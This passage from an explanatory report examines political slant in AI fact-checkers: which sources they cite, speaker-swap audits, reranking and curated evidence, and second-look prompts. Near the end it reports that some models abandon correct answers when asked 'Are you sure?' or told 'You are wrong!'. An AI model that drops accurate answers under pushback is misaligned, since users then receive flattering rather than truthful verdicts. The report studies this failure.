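A model that chose sites only for their reliability would produce the same pattern if Democrats shared reliable sites more often than Republicans did. DeVerna and colleagues mention both this explanation and bias in the model or its search tool, but don't choose between them.

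The result held when the analysis was repeated with a second list of quality ratings. But that list combines several sets of ratings, including NewsGuard's, so it is a weak test of whether the raters themselves lean politically.

A better test would compare what the model cited with what it could have cited, using only sites with similar reliability ratings:

relative preference = (left cited / right cited) / (left available / right available)

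Suppose a search returns 240 reliable pages from left-leaning sites and 60 from right-leaning ones, a ratio of 4 to 1. A model that cites 80 of the left-leaning pages and 20 of the right-leaning ones keeps the same ratio, so its relative preference is 1 and it has added no lean. If it cites 90 and 10, a ratio of 9 to 1, its relative preference is 9 divided by 4, or 2.25.

This test needs a record of the search results as well as the citations. In *Inside AI's election news diet*, Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) recorded what five models searched for, found and cited on that year's US Senate races. Grok often read the New York Times, although its developer has tried to make it less "woke", so a model's intended politics do not reliably predict which sources it reads.

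Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, chose which pages the models could use. They collected 1,340 pairs of news articles from 2024. Each pair covered the same event, with one article from an outlet that the ratings site AllSides places on the left and one from an outlet it places on the right. GPT-4o wrote a question that either article could answer. Each model answered the question with citations, once with the left-leaning outlet's article first and once with it second.

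The team summarised the result with a citation preference index:

CPI = (L − R) / (L + R) × 100%

where L and R are the numbers of citations to left- and right-leaning articles. An index of 10% means 55 left citations for every 45 right ones. In the table, the left share is calculated from the index, and the last two columns give the models' accuracy when asked which way an article leaned.

| Model | CPI | Left share of citations | Lean identified from text alone | Lean identified from outlet's name alone |
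|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.0% | 52.5% | 54.4% | 81.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.7% | 53.3% | 58.6% | 96.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 6.8% | 53.4% | 58.3% | 97.7% |
| GPT-4o | 9.2% | 54.6% | 63.6% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 10.6% | 55.3% | 56.5% | 92.9% |

All five models, which date from 2024, cited the left-leaning article more often. When Dai and colleagues removed the outlets' names, most of the preference disappeared. When they swapped the names, so that the left-leaning article appeared to come from the right-leaning outlet, the preference nearly reversed. The models therefore responded mainly to the names, which is consistent with how poorly they recognised an article's politics from its text. Six ordinary retrieval programs given the same pairs showed no consistent preference for either side.

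*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) reports a similar experiment in which models chose among a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning article. Most models preferred left-leaning and centrist outlets when the outlets were named. In both studies, telling the model to avoid bias did little to reduce its preference and sometimes strengthened it.

These experiments still don't rule out a preference for reliable outlets. Dai and colleagues matched the articles on event, length and relevance, but not on the reliability of the outlets. If the left-leaning outlets in the pairs had better reputations on average, a model that chose articles by reputation alone would also follow the outlets' names. Repeating the experiment with pairs of equally rated outlets would separate political slant from a preference for reliability.

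The preference is also too small to explain most of the imbalance Yang found. The most one-sided model in Dai's test cited about 1.24 left-leaning articles for each right-leaning one, while the least one-sided company's models in Yang's data cited about 20. If outlet names had the same effect in Yang's data, the models would have been choosing from a pool that already favoured left-leaning sites by about 16 to 1. The comparison is rough because the models and definitions differ, but it suggests that most of the imbalance arises before the model chooses among comparable articles.

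Ordinary search engines are one likely source of political slant. Yang cites earlier audits in which Google tended to show more left-leaning outlets. Yang also describes a study in which a search tool built on GPT-4o leaned slightly less to the left than Google News but returned more low-quality pages.

A political lean in the sources a model cites affects its verdicts only if those sources misstate or omit facts in a way that favours one side. A model may also cite an article to reject its claims.

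### New partisan sites

Partisan sites built to influence chatbots threaten verdicts more directly, and they have appeared on both sides of US politics. The Ballot Brief is an AI-written election guide run by one man. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) quotes Washington Post tests in which ChatGPT cited the guide in 22% of its answers about the 2026 election and Microsoft's Copilot in 75%. Claude at first used voter guides from established nonprofits, but in a second round of tests it often linked to the Ballot Brief.

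*Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) describes sites of unknown origin that targeted important races for the House of Representatives. ChatGPT used these sites in its answers, while Google's products did not promote them.

Neither report measured how many false statements the chatbots repeated as a result. But individual House races get little national coverage, which makes them data voids where a new site can easily reach the top of the search results.

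Audits of citations can miss the newest partisan sites if they drop sites that have no lean score. DomainDemo's data stops in 2022, so it has no score for a site that started in 2026. The auditor should instead list every unrated site that the checker cites more than a few times and have someone review each one.

### Swapping the speaker

An auditor can test whether politics affects a verdict by giving a model the same claim and evidence but changing the name or party of the person who made the claim. DeVerna and colleagues named the originator of every claim in their prompt and told the model that the name was there to help, so a model could have relied partly on the speaker's reputation.

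Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Western Politics*, ran a related test on six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. They wrote pairs of sentences that differed only in the party or leader named, and asked each model which sentence was more logically plausible. They asked three times and also reversed the order of the names.

In the US pairs, the models linked positive statements to Democrats 600 times and to Republicans 48 times. They linked negative statements to Republicans 580 times and to Democrats 43 times. Some of the negative statements were serious accusations, such as systemic embezzlement. In India, the governing BJP received both the most positive and the most negative associations, so the results there don't show a simple preference for one side.

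The US figures look extreme partly because of the forced choice. A model that gives one sentence a 51% chance of being the better answer may choose it every time, so a tiny preference can look like a total one. The sentences were also general descriptions of parties and leaders, with no evidence to weigh. The test shows which associations the models have, but not how often those associations would change a fact-checking verdict.

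AlphaGalileo's press release *AI evaluates texts without bias* describes a study in which researchers told models who had written a text. This information changed how much the models agreed with the text, and even the author's nationality could have an effect. The task is closer to fact-checking because the models assessed a full text, but agreeing with an argument is still different from judging whether a factual claim is true.

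To test verdicts, the auditor needs claims that either party could plausibly make and whose truth doesn't depend on the speaker. "Unemployment fell last year" would work, but "I voted against the bill" would not, because changing the speaker may change the right answer. The claims should also be too new or obscure for the model to know who really made them. The auditor then gives the model each claim three times, once with no speaker, once with a speaker from one party and once with a speaker from the other.

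Suppose an auditor tests 300 claims, and the checker gives the A and B versions different verdicts on 32 of them. It rates 24 of these false only when the speaker is from A, and 8 false only when the speaker is from B. If the names had no effect, the 32 claims would split about evenly, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Overall, the checker rates 16 more of the 300 claims false when the speaker is from A, a difference of about 5 percentage points.

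The user's identity may also matter. CITP's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes an audit by a Princeton research centre shortly before the 2026 midterm elections. The centre had 160 Americans ask the same questions in their own ChatGPT accounts, twice with the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI judges from different companies rated the slant of each answer from −3 to +3, and the centre concluded that the answers depended on who was asking. An auditor could test fact-checking verdicts the same way, counting errors instead of rating slant.

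### Error rates by side

Swapping speakers' names can't reveal every error that favors one side. A checker might give the same verdict whoever the speaker is and still misjudge one party's typical claims because its sources cover those subjects badly. To detect this, the auditor has to compare the false-flag and miss rates on claims that each side really made.

Grok is an obvious candidate for a test of political slant. *@Grok Is This True?*, by Renault, Mosleh and Rand, covers about 1.67 million fact-checking requests that X users made to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. Users who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans, while those who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats.

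*Fact-check?* also tested accuracy, using 188 posts rated by three professional fact-checkers. Grok-3, a 2025 model, agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other (59.3%). Matching their rate of agreement is a low standard, and the figure doesn't show whether Grok-3's disagreements favoured one party.

A sample of 188 posts would also be too small to settle that question. If half the posts came from each party and half of those were true, the auditor would have 47 true posts per party. If the model wrongly flagged around 20% of each party's true posts, the margin of error on the gap between the parties would be about 16 percentage points in either direction.

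PolitiFact's archive is large enough for a first test of political slant. DeVerna and colleagues collected 24,611 claims from it, along with who made each one, so an auditor could sort the politicians by party and calculate both error rates for each party. A gap between parties would justify further investigation but wouldn't prove bias, because leakage or PolitiFact's choice of claims could also produce one.

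### Two bots with different sources

He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, tested what happens when a developer deliberately slants a fact-checker. They built two chatbots on GPT-5.1 with live web search. One could search only left-leaning outlets, such as the Guardian and MSNBC, and the other only right-leaning ones, such as Fox News and Breitbart. They instructed each chatbot to reflect its side's principles and to cite a fact-checking source, such as Snopes, where possible.

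Half of the 132 headlines were true and half were false. Within each group, half favoured one party and half the other, according to ratings from a separate sample of 356 people. In the first study, 412 US adults used both bots. In the second, 293 people chose which one to use. The ranges below cover both studies.

| Headlines labelled correctly | Left bot | Right bot |
|---|---|---|
| False headlines | 90–91% | 85–91% |
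| True headlines | 88–91% | 80–86% |

The right-leaning bot did slightly worse, mainly on true headlines. One possible reason is that 62% of the true headlines came from Reuters and the Associated Press, and the right-leaning outlets may not have covered all of those stories. The experiment can't separate the effect of the sources from that of the political instructions, because the bots differed in both. Access to fact-checking sites probably also made the two bots' results more similar than they would have been with news sources alone.

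The main results don't separate these errors by which party a headline favoured. The right bot's extra errors might fall mostly on headlines that favour Democrats, which would be political bias, or equally on both sides, which would mean only that the bot is less accurate. The headlines are already balanced by party, so this comparison is possible.

Participants rated their trust in each headline on a five-point scale before and after they used a bot. The table shows the average change.

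| Headline and bot's verdict | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True headline, called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True headline, called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False headline, called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False headline, called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

When a bot wrongly called a true headline false, these users' trust fell about as much as a correct verdict would have raised it. Wrongly calling a false headline true had a smaller effect, so an auditor shouldn't assume that the two kinds of error matter equally.

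People also listened to bots whose politics they didn't share. In the first study, a correct "true" verdict raised trust less when both the bot and the headline were politically distant from the participant, but false headlines showed no such pattern. *Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation* (2025) found a similar result for fact-checkers with a stated political lean. Their warnings lowered the perceived accuracy of fake news from 3.31 to 2.34 when the fact-checker shared the participant's politics and to 2.31 when it didn't.

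This helps when the verdicts are correct, but it also means that users can't be relied on to discount a slanted checker's mistakes. When people could choose a bot, 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning one and 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. If many checkers leaned openly left or right, liberals and conservatives would each mostly see the errors of checkers that share their slant.

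### Biased verdicts or unequal falsehood?

When a fact-checking model rejects more of one party's claims, some people take this as evidence of bias. They can point out that language models express Democratic-leaning opinions, prefer the names of left-leaning outlets and associate Republicans with negative statements. They can also argue that fact-checkers' labels lean left.

Others reply that the party may make more false claims, in which case an accurate checker would reject more of its claims, as in the earlier worked example. They can cite X, where notes written by users also flag Republicans more often. *Request a Note* (2025) found the same asymmetry among posts for which users had requested a note. The paper says this could reflect bias in which posts note writers choose, or real differences in how much misleading content each side posts.

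Both explanations can be true at once, because a checker can learn the difference between the parties and apply it to individual claims. Suppose 60% of side A's claims are false and 40% of side B's. A checker finds weak evidence for a claim, which is 1.2 times as likely to turn up if the claim is true as if it is false. If it uses the speaker's side as a clue, its odds that the claim is true are:

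- **Side A:** (40 / 60) × 1.2 = 0.8, a probability of 44%
- **Side B:** (60 / 40) × 1.2 = 1.8, a probability of 64%

The checker rejects the claim if it comes from party A and accepts it if it comes from party B, although the evidence is identical. Using the speaker's party this way can reduce the total number of errors. But even though the difference between the parties is real, this creates directional error because the checker rejects more of A's true claims.

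Totals can't separate the explanations, but other data can.

| Test | What bias in the checker predicts | What unequal falsehood alone predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the speaker's party | Verdicts change, if the bias comes from the name | Verdicts stay the same |
| Compare error rates on claims of similar difficulty | One side has more false flags or fewer misses | Both rates are similar |
| Test equal numbers of true and false claims from each side | One side still gets more "refuted" verdicts | The difference disappears |

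An auditor could avoid relying on fact-checkers' choice of claims by drawing sentences at random from debates, speeches and campaign advertisements, and keeping every checkable one. A politically mixed panel would then label these claims from the evidence, without seeing who said them unless the claim depends on the speaker. If panel members from different parties disagree about which claims are true, the auditor should report the model's error rates under each group's labels.

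Such an audit would need about 680 true claims from each side to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false-flag rates of 10% and 15%. It would need a similar number of false claims to do the same for miss rates. The speaker swap needs far fewer claims because it compares each claim with itself, so it makes sense to run it first.

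## Reducing bias by controlling the evidence

If an audit traces a bias to the evidence, a developer can often reduce it without retraining the model, by changing which documents the model reads or giving it more information about who published them. Both remedies depend on someone's judgement of what counts as good evidence, so they can also introduce bias.

### Curated fact-checks

One remedy is to give the model documents chosen in advance, either instead of web search or in addition to it. DeVerna and colleagues tested this and also analyzed the sites that models cite. They gave 6,137 PolitiFact claims to 15 models, the newest from March 2025. Each model had to choose one of PolitiFact's six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or answer "not enough information".

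The researchers built the curated collection by having GPT-3.5 write one-paragraph summaries of 24,451 PolitiFact articles. For each claim, a search program found the summaries closest to it in meaning and added three, six or nine of them to the prompt. The table shows macro F1 scores, and the last column gives the scores with six summaries.

| Model | No evidence | Web search | Curated summaries |
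|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| o1 (reasoning model) | 0.38 | not tested | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.25 | not tested | 0.89 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 0.20 | not tested | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | not tested | 0.38 |

Without evidence, the standard models had F1 scores of roughly 0.1 to 0.3. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, scored only 0.06 higher on average. Web search helped OpenAI's models a good deal but not Google's, which rarely cited any pages. Curated summaries raised F1 by 233% on average.

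The 233% gain is so large partly because the starting scores were so low. Llama 3.2 11B gained 351% by going from 0.15 to 0.66, while the search version of GPT-4o gained 21% by going from 0.76 to 0.92. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* calls the 233% a gain in accuracy, but it is a gain in macro F1. The starting scores were low partly because choosing among six ratings is hard. In an earlier study, GPT-3 got nearly 70% of PolitiFact claims right when it only had to choose between true and false.

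A more serious limitation is that every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. The search program placed the matching summary among the first three for 96% of claims, so the model was usually given the correct rating. The experiment therefore mostly measures how well a model can find and use an existing fact-check.

This is still useful, because politicians repeat themselves and old rumours come back. But one newsroom's archive covers only a small part of what people want checked. In the earlier comparison of Snopes and PolitiFact, only about 6% of Snopes's claims had a counterpart at PolitiFact. A checker relying only on PolitiFact's archive would presumably find no match for most of the others.

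When the search missed the matching summary, the models often gave a rating anyway instead of answering "not enough information". The results don't show how well the models would judge a new claim from good evidence that doesn't include a verdict. Shah came closer to testing this by removing the verdicts from published fact-checks, but used only two small models.

Benchmarks can also make new claims look easier to check than they are by including evidence published after the claim was made. Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, worked out publication dates for AVeriTeC's evidence. Accuracy was 78.2% with only the pages shown to have existed when the claim was made and 84.4% with the full set. They attribute about half of the gap to hindsight. The rest arose because the restricted set had less evidence, as they had to leave out many pages they couldn't date. The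 gap was negligible on QuanTemp++, a set of numerical claims whose evidence includes few later pages.

The DeVerna experiment also can't show whether curated evidence reduces political bias. PolitiFact supplied both the summaries and the reference verdicts, so a model that copied a slanted verdict would have been marked correct.

Web search may have become more dependable since then. In *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), search raised accuracy on claim checks by 27 to 42 points for every configuration tested. But some models often answered from the short snippets on the results page without opening any pages. Answers based on snippets alone were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model opened a page and cited it. The questions may also have differed between the two groups, which could explain part of the gap. Still, requiring models to open the pages they cite is an easy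 control.

### Telling the model about its sources

A developer who keeps web search can tell the model who published each page. In *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (IJCAI 2025), Ge, Wu and colleagues built a benchmark called CONFACT to test this. They turned 3,180 fact-checked claims into yes-or-no questions, searched Google for each and kept the top ten pages. GPT-4 found pages on both sides for 611 claims, and human annotators confirmed the conflict for 287 of them.

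One of the claims is that Paul Pogba retired from international football because of French President Emmanuel Macron's comments on Islamist terrorism. Mehr News Agency, an Iranian outlet, reported that the comments had "reportedly persuaded" him to quit. The BBC reported that Pogba called such stories "total fake" and planned legal action.

Ge and colleagues took information about publishers from Media Bias/Fact Check, a volunteer-run American website that rates news outlets. They used it to remove documents from unreliable outlets, to rerank passages, and to add a note about the publisher beside each passage. The table shows macro F1 on the 287 confirmed conflicts for three open models.

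| Method | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote among passages | 49.1 | 49.1 | 49.1 |
| Direct answer | 63.8 | 67.8 | 67.9 |
| Direct answer, unreliable outlets removed | 63.0 | 67.8 | 68.2 |
| Direct answer, ranking adjusted for credibility | 60.5 | 61.7 | 64.1 |
| Direct answer with notes on publishers | 66.5 | 68.1 | 69.8 |
| Step-by-step answer | 65.5 | 64.3 | 68.0 |
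| Step-by-step answer with notes on publishers | 66.1 | 67.8 | 72.4 |

The notes helped in every case, but only by about 0.3 to 4.5 points. Ge and colleagues report a 10-point gain in F1 for Llama on the larger set of 611 claims, but their published scores show a gain of about 3 points when the prompt style stays the same. GPT-4o had no clear advantage over the open models.

Majority voting was 82.9% accurate, barely better than always answering "no", which would have been 82.2% accurate. Voting counts every page equally, even if some are unreliable or copied from each other.

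The amount of text the models saw mattered more than the publisher notes. When Ge and colleagues replaced the five paragraphs with five single sentences and kept the notes, F1 for direct answers fell by 8.9 points for Llama and 5.8 for Qwen. Ten paragraphs worked no better than five. For a developer with a limited budget, giving the model whole passages is therefore a higher priority than adding publisher notes.

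### Media background checks

*Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning* (Schlichtkrull, 2024) proposed media background checks, which are short descriptions of an outlet's owners, funding, known slant and failed fact-checks. Unlike a score, a background check can show why an outlet may be unreliable on one subject and useful on another.

To test whether these checks help a model, Schlichtkrull had GPT-4 answer questions on controversial or false claims, using one retrieved document at a time. GPT-4 answered each of 20 question-document pairs twice, once with a background check and once without. Eleven researchers in language technology compared the answers. They preferred the answer with the check in 165 of 220 comparisons, preferred the one without in 26, and judged the two equally good in 29. They also rated how misleading the answers were on a scale from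 1 to 5, giving 1.57 to those with checks and 2.58 to those without.

These ratings are encouraging, but they measure readers' preferences, not accuracy. An answer that mentions an outlet's bad record may seem careful even when its conclusion is wrong. The 220 comparisons also cover only 20 pairs. CONFACT, which did measure accuracy, found a much smaller benefit.

Writing the checks automatically is still difficult. Schlichtkrull compared generated checks with those on Media Bias/Fact Check. GPT-3.5 reproduced 22.7% of the facts from memory and 26.1% with Google search. In *MEDIAREF*, Nichols, Schlichtkrull and Ousidhoum (2026) repeated the test on 200 outlets with newer models and a stored collection of 21,921 documents. No model reproduced more than 30% of the facts. GPT-5-mini reproduced 24.8% without the documents and 27.8% with them, though it contradicted fewer of the facts than the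 other models.

The scoring method exaggerates the problem somewhat, because human-written checks scored only 84.1% when Schlichtkrull compared them with themselves. Some omissions, such as an editor's name, also matter little. But ten generated checks that Schlichtkrull examined by hand omitted three failed fact-checks, which are among the most useful facts for judging an outlet. A developer would do better to have people write notes on the outlets that the checker retrieves most often, and to label the rest "unrated".

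### Can models rate news sites themselves?

A developer could avoid this work by asking the model which sites to trust. Yang and Menczer (2023) tested this in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, which they later updated with models from 2024. They gave nine models the web addresses of 7,523 news sites and asked for a credibility rating from 0 to 1, or −1 if the model didn't know the site.

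The models' ratings correlated strongly with each other, at 0.79 on average, but only moderately with those of human experts, at 0.50. Agreement among models is therefore weak evidence that they are right, since they may have learned the same descriptions from similar training text. Only 41% of the sites received ratings from all nine models. Larger models more often responded that a site was unfamiliar, while smaller ones made more mistakes. Five of the nine confused the American Lyme Disease Foundation's site with the Animal Legal Defense Fund's, which has a similar address.

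Seven of the nine models also overrated left-leaning sites relative to right-leaning ones, compared with the experts' ratings. Telling a model to answer as a political independent reduced this bias, while telling it to answer as a Republican or a Democrat usually shifted its ratings towards that side's outlets. A checker that adapts to its user's politics could therefore rate the same source differently for different users.

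*News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans* (Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt, 2026) found much closer agreement with experts, between 0.80 and 0.93, for three open models on 47 American and German outlets. These outlets were well known enough to appear in public surveys, and the models may have memorised the experts' ratings. GPT-OSS 120B named one of the study's rating sources in 1.8% of its explanations.

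Neither study shows that a model can judge a recently created site, which is what a fact-checker most needs when dealing with new partisan or propaganda sites. *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs* describes a more structured approach, in which the model answers questions based on the criteria professional fact-checkers use to rate outlets. A person can review the answers, but the model still needs reliable information about the site.

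### Filtering and ranking by reliability

Ratings can decide which documents reach the model at all. A blocklist removes outlets with bad ratings, while an allow-list removes every outlet without a good one. A gentler method keeps all the documents but moves reliable ones up the ranking. Ge and colleagues added credibility to relevance:

score = relevance + β × credibility

where β sets how much credibility counts. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiplied the two instead. In their test on 120 health documents, the share of good documents among the top five rose from 48% to 72%. The documents carried labels that identified the unreliable sources, and the test measured the quality of the search results, not the verdicts.

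CONFACT did measure verdicts, and ranking by credibility made all three models worse. An example with invented scores shows how this can happen. Suppose Mehr's report on Pogba has a relevance of 0.9 and a credibility of 0.2. The BBC's report on his denial scores 0.7 and 0.9, and a BBC article about Macron's speech that doesn't mention Pogba scores 0.6 and 0.9. With credibility weighted by β = 0.5, the totals are 1.00, 1.15 and 1.05. The denial correctly moves to the top, but the article about the speech also overtakes Mehr's report. If the model receives only the top two documents, it gets the denial without the report being denied.

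A developer can limit this problem by first dropping documents that don't address the claim and then using credibility to rank the rest.

Removing unreliable outlets changed CONFACT scores by less than a point in either direction, perhaps because many outlets had no rating. When Ge and colleagues filled the gaps with ratings based on AI-generated background checks, filtering lowered F1 by 5.1 points for Llama, 2.2 for Qwen and 1.6 for Mistral. Automatic ratings are therefore a poor basis for deleting evidence, but they are safer for choosing which outlets a person should review first.

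### Removing copies

Repetition can make a model favour a less reliable source, so a checker should remove copies before the final model reads the evidence. Lu and Setiawan treated two texts as near-duplicates when their Jaccard index, the measure of overlap used earlier to compare search results, was at least 0.8. If two articles each contain 100 distinct words, they must share at least 89 to reach that level. Two such articles that share 80 words have an index of only 0.67 and both stay in, so a site can get past the filter by rewording a story.

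*A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (2025) goes further and selects for variety with a method called maximal marginal relevance. In its usual form, the method picks documents one at a time by the score:

λ × similarity to the claim − (1 − λ) × similarity to the closest document already picked

A lower λ gives more weight to variety. This method penalises reworded copies as well as exact ones. But it can also penalise a second outlet that confirmed the story independently, because two accurate reports of one event will resemble each other. A safer approach is to group articles that cite the same original report and count each group as one source.

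The checker also has to choose which copy to keep. An archived copy of JoBlo's Connery story, saved before the site added its correction, would be almost identical to the current page. A filter that kept the older copy would delete the correction.

### Searching for both sides and in several languages

In its normal search, a checker can also run the supporting, refuting and neutral queries that an auditor uses to test it. It pools the results so that it doesn't depend on one slanted query. This takes three times as many searches.

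A less obvious problem is false balance. If 50 good pages refute a claim and one blog supports it, a rule that gives each side half the space will make the question look open. The pooled results should therefore be chosen for relevance and reliability, without a quota for either side. The list should also stay short, since ten paragraphs worked no better than five in CONFACT.

The expected benefit is modest when the document collection is already good. In the HerO experiment, the prompt for balanced passages scored barely higher than the default. The gain could be larger on the open web, where a slanted query can fail to retrieve the best page.

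Searching in several languages helps when the best evidence isn't in the language of the question. For a claim about Taiwan, a checker could search in English and Mandarin, and in the user's language if that is different. At least one Mandarin query should name outlets from places with a free press, because mainland state media may otherwise fill the results.

Support for this remedy is indirect. Translating claims into English helped in Shah's test, but Shah supplied the evidence and did not test multilingual search. Shah also warns that translation loses some context, so the developer should keep the original text beside the translation for a person to check names, dates and quotations.

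### Filling a data void

Filters can't help if nobody has published a reliable page about a claim. A fact-checker, newspaper or public agency then has to write one. Full Fact's tests showed that a chatbot may correct an error within days of a fact-check appearing, although some chatbots kept repeating it.

In the simplified model of search used earlier, where the engine picks pages at random, a new reliable page helps most when the topic has no other reliable pages and duplicates of false stories have been removed. Suppose a topic has 100 copies of one false story and five reliable pages. About 95% of the results will be false. Adding a reliable page lowers that only to 94%, while removing all but one copy of the false story lowers it to 17%. If the topic has no reliable pages, all the results will still be false after the duplicates are removed, but adding one reliable page then lowers the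 share to 50%.

Publishers can make a correction page easier to find by stating the claim in plain words near the top, naming the people involved and allowing AI systems to read the page. A page in the language where the rumour is spreading will probably help more than one in English. The main risk of publishing a correction is drawing attention to a rumour that few people have seen. If the checker searches a document collection run by its developer, adding the correction there avoids that risk but helps only that checker's users.

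### Who decides which sources are reliable?

Critics object that ratings and allow-lists build their makers' bias into the checker. Wenzel Neves and colleagues found some support for this when they compared Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings of 27 American outlets with how much the public trusted each outlet. The ratings correlated with trust at 0.72 among Democrats, 0.77 among independents and −0.47 among Republicans, though the Republican figure wasn't statistically significant. Many Republicans would probably still see a filter based on these ratings as favouring the other side. The site also uses an American scale of left and right, which may not suit outlets in other countries, such as Germany.

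Public trust doesn't establish accuracy, however, because a party's supporters can trust an outlet that publishes falsehoods. Yang and Menczer cite research in which six sets of expert ratings largely agreed. They also cite an experiment in which the combined ratings of people on both sides of politics correlated strongly with the experts' ratings. The second result is better evidence against partisan bias in the ratings, because the experts could all share the same political lean.

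Even accurate ratings of outlets can lead to wrong verdicts on individual claims. In April 2020 Facebook treated the claim that COVID-19 was made in a laboratory as false and removed posts that repeated it. It reversed the policy on 27 May 2021, when the possibility of a laboratory leak had begun to get serious attention. Lu and Setiawan use this case to show how the available knowledge about a claim can change. A checker limited to sources that dismissed the claim in 2020 would have answered "refuted", although the origin of the virus was still unsettled.

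Allow-lists disproportionately exclude small, local and foreign outlets, which often have no rating. Media Bias/Fact Check covers almost 7,000 organisations, yet it had reports on only 29 of the 40 sources in Schlichtkrull's human tests, and 9 of those reports were incomplete or lacked crucial information. Background checks don't fully solve the problem either because, as Schlichtkrull points out, they rely on other sources whose reliability someone would also have to check.

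A developer can reduce the harm in several ways:

- Treat "unrated" and "unreliable" as different labels, and send an unrated page to a person if the verdict depends on it.
- Judge court records, official statistics and other original documents individually, whatever the rating of the site that hosts them.
- Run the checker with two rating lists whose makers have different politics, and review every claim on which the verdict changes.
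- Save the documents that the filter removes. An auditor can then test true claims that small outlets reported first and see whether the filter raises the false-flag rate.

### One claim with and without the controls

The Pogba claim shows how these steps work together. Suppose a checker searches for the exact words of the claim and reads only the first five pages returned. These are Mehr's report, three copies of it on other sites and an article about Macron's speech. The BBC's report comes sixth, so the checker misses it. The reports from Mehr and the BBC are real, but the other search results are invented.

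| Step | Without controls | With controls |
|---|---|---|
| Query | The claim, word for word | Neutral, supporting and refuting queries |
| Pages found | Mehr, three copies, the speech | The same five and the BBC |
| Pages after removing copies | Five | Three |
| Pages after dropping irrelevant ones | Five | Two: Mehr and the BBC |
| Publisher notes | None | Mehr has a poor rating, the BBC a good one |
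| Text shown to the model | One sentence from each page | Full paragraphs, including Pogba's denial |
| Likely verdict | Supported | Refuted |

The refuting query makes the most difference here, because without it the model would never see the denial. The other steps make the model less likely to favor Mehr's report once it has both. If the curated collection held a fact-check of the story, the checker could find the answer in one search, but should still confirm that the fact-check covers the same claim.

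If the user asks before Pogba has responded, the BBC's report doesn't exist yet, so no query can find it. Without the controls, the model reads the same story four times and will probably answer "supported". With them, it reads one report from an outlet with a poor rating, and the best verdict is "not enough evidence". A blocklist would lead to the same verdict, but the checker could no longer tell the user where the story came from.

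The controls would have the same effect if the story were true and Mehr had reported it first. The checker would withhold a correct "supported" verdict until a second source confirmed the news. A developer has to test the controls on true breaking stories as well as false ones to find out how often this happens.

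## Correcting the judgement and deciding when to withhold it

A checker can reach the wrong verdict even with good evidence. A developer can try to improve its judgement by making the model reconsider, consulting several models or training the model further. If the verdict still isn't reliable enough, the checker can withhold it and pass the claim to a person.

### Asking for a second look

The easiest remedy is a follow-up question. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, Bothell, told NPR that chatbots usually give a better answer when he asks them to take a "second whack" at a question by going back over the evidence and sources. The blog post *sorting prompt* quotes his explanation that a "wrong" response is often a first pass at describing what people believe, and that the chatbot can weigh those beliefs against each other on a second pass.

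Caulfield advises against hinting at the answer. Willison (2025), in *Is the LLM response wrong, or have you just failed to iterate*, describes one of Caulfield's examples, a supposed photo of Shirley Slade, an American wartime pilot. Google's AI Mode usually handled the photo correctly but occasionally treated it as real. Caulfield then asked for the evidence for and against the photo being real. The reply began neutrally and concluded that the photo was fake.

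This advice comes from experience, and some of the improvement may be due to chance. If a chatbot gets a question wrong one time in ten, asking the original question again will usually fix the error too. An auditor should therefore compare the answer to the follow-up with the answer from a fresh run of the original question.

Some follow-up questions seriously harm models' answers. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) gave models 200 maths and reasoning questions without access to search, then asked "Are you sure?"

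| Model | Right at first | Right answers lost | Wrong answers fixed | Right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 2 | 7 | 174 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 9 | 10 | 132 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 72 | 6 | 67 |

When the follow-up was "You are wrong!", Claude's correct answers fell from 131 to 49, while GPT-5.2's fell only to 114. Developers therefore have to test the exact follow-up wording on the model they plan to use.

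If a checker starts with accuracy *a*, loses a share *b* of its right answers and fixes a share *f* of its wrong ones, then:

new accuracy = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)f

On a second look, GPT-5.2 lost 54% of its right answers and fixed 9% of its wrong ones. A checker that is 80% accurate has four right verdicts for every wrong one, so a second look helps only if the share of right verdicts it loses is less than a quarter of the share of wrong verdicts it fixes. At 95% accuracy, the share lost must be less than a nineteenth of the share fixed.

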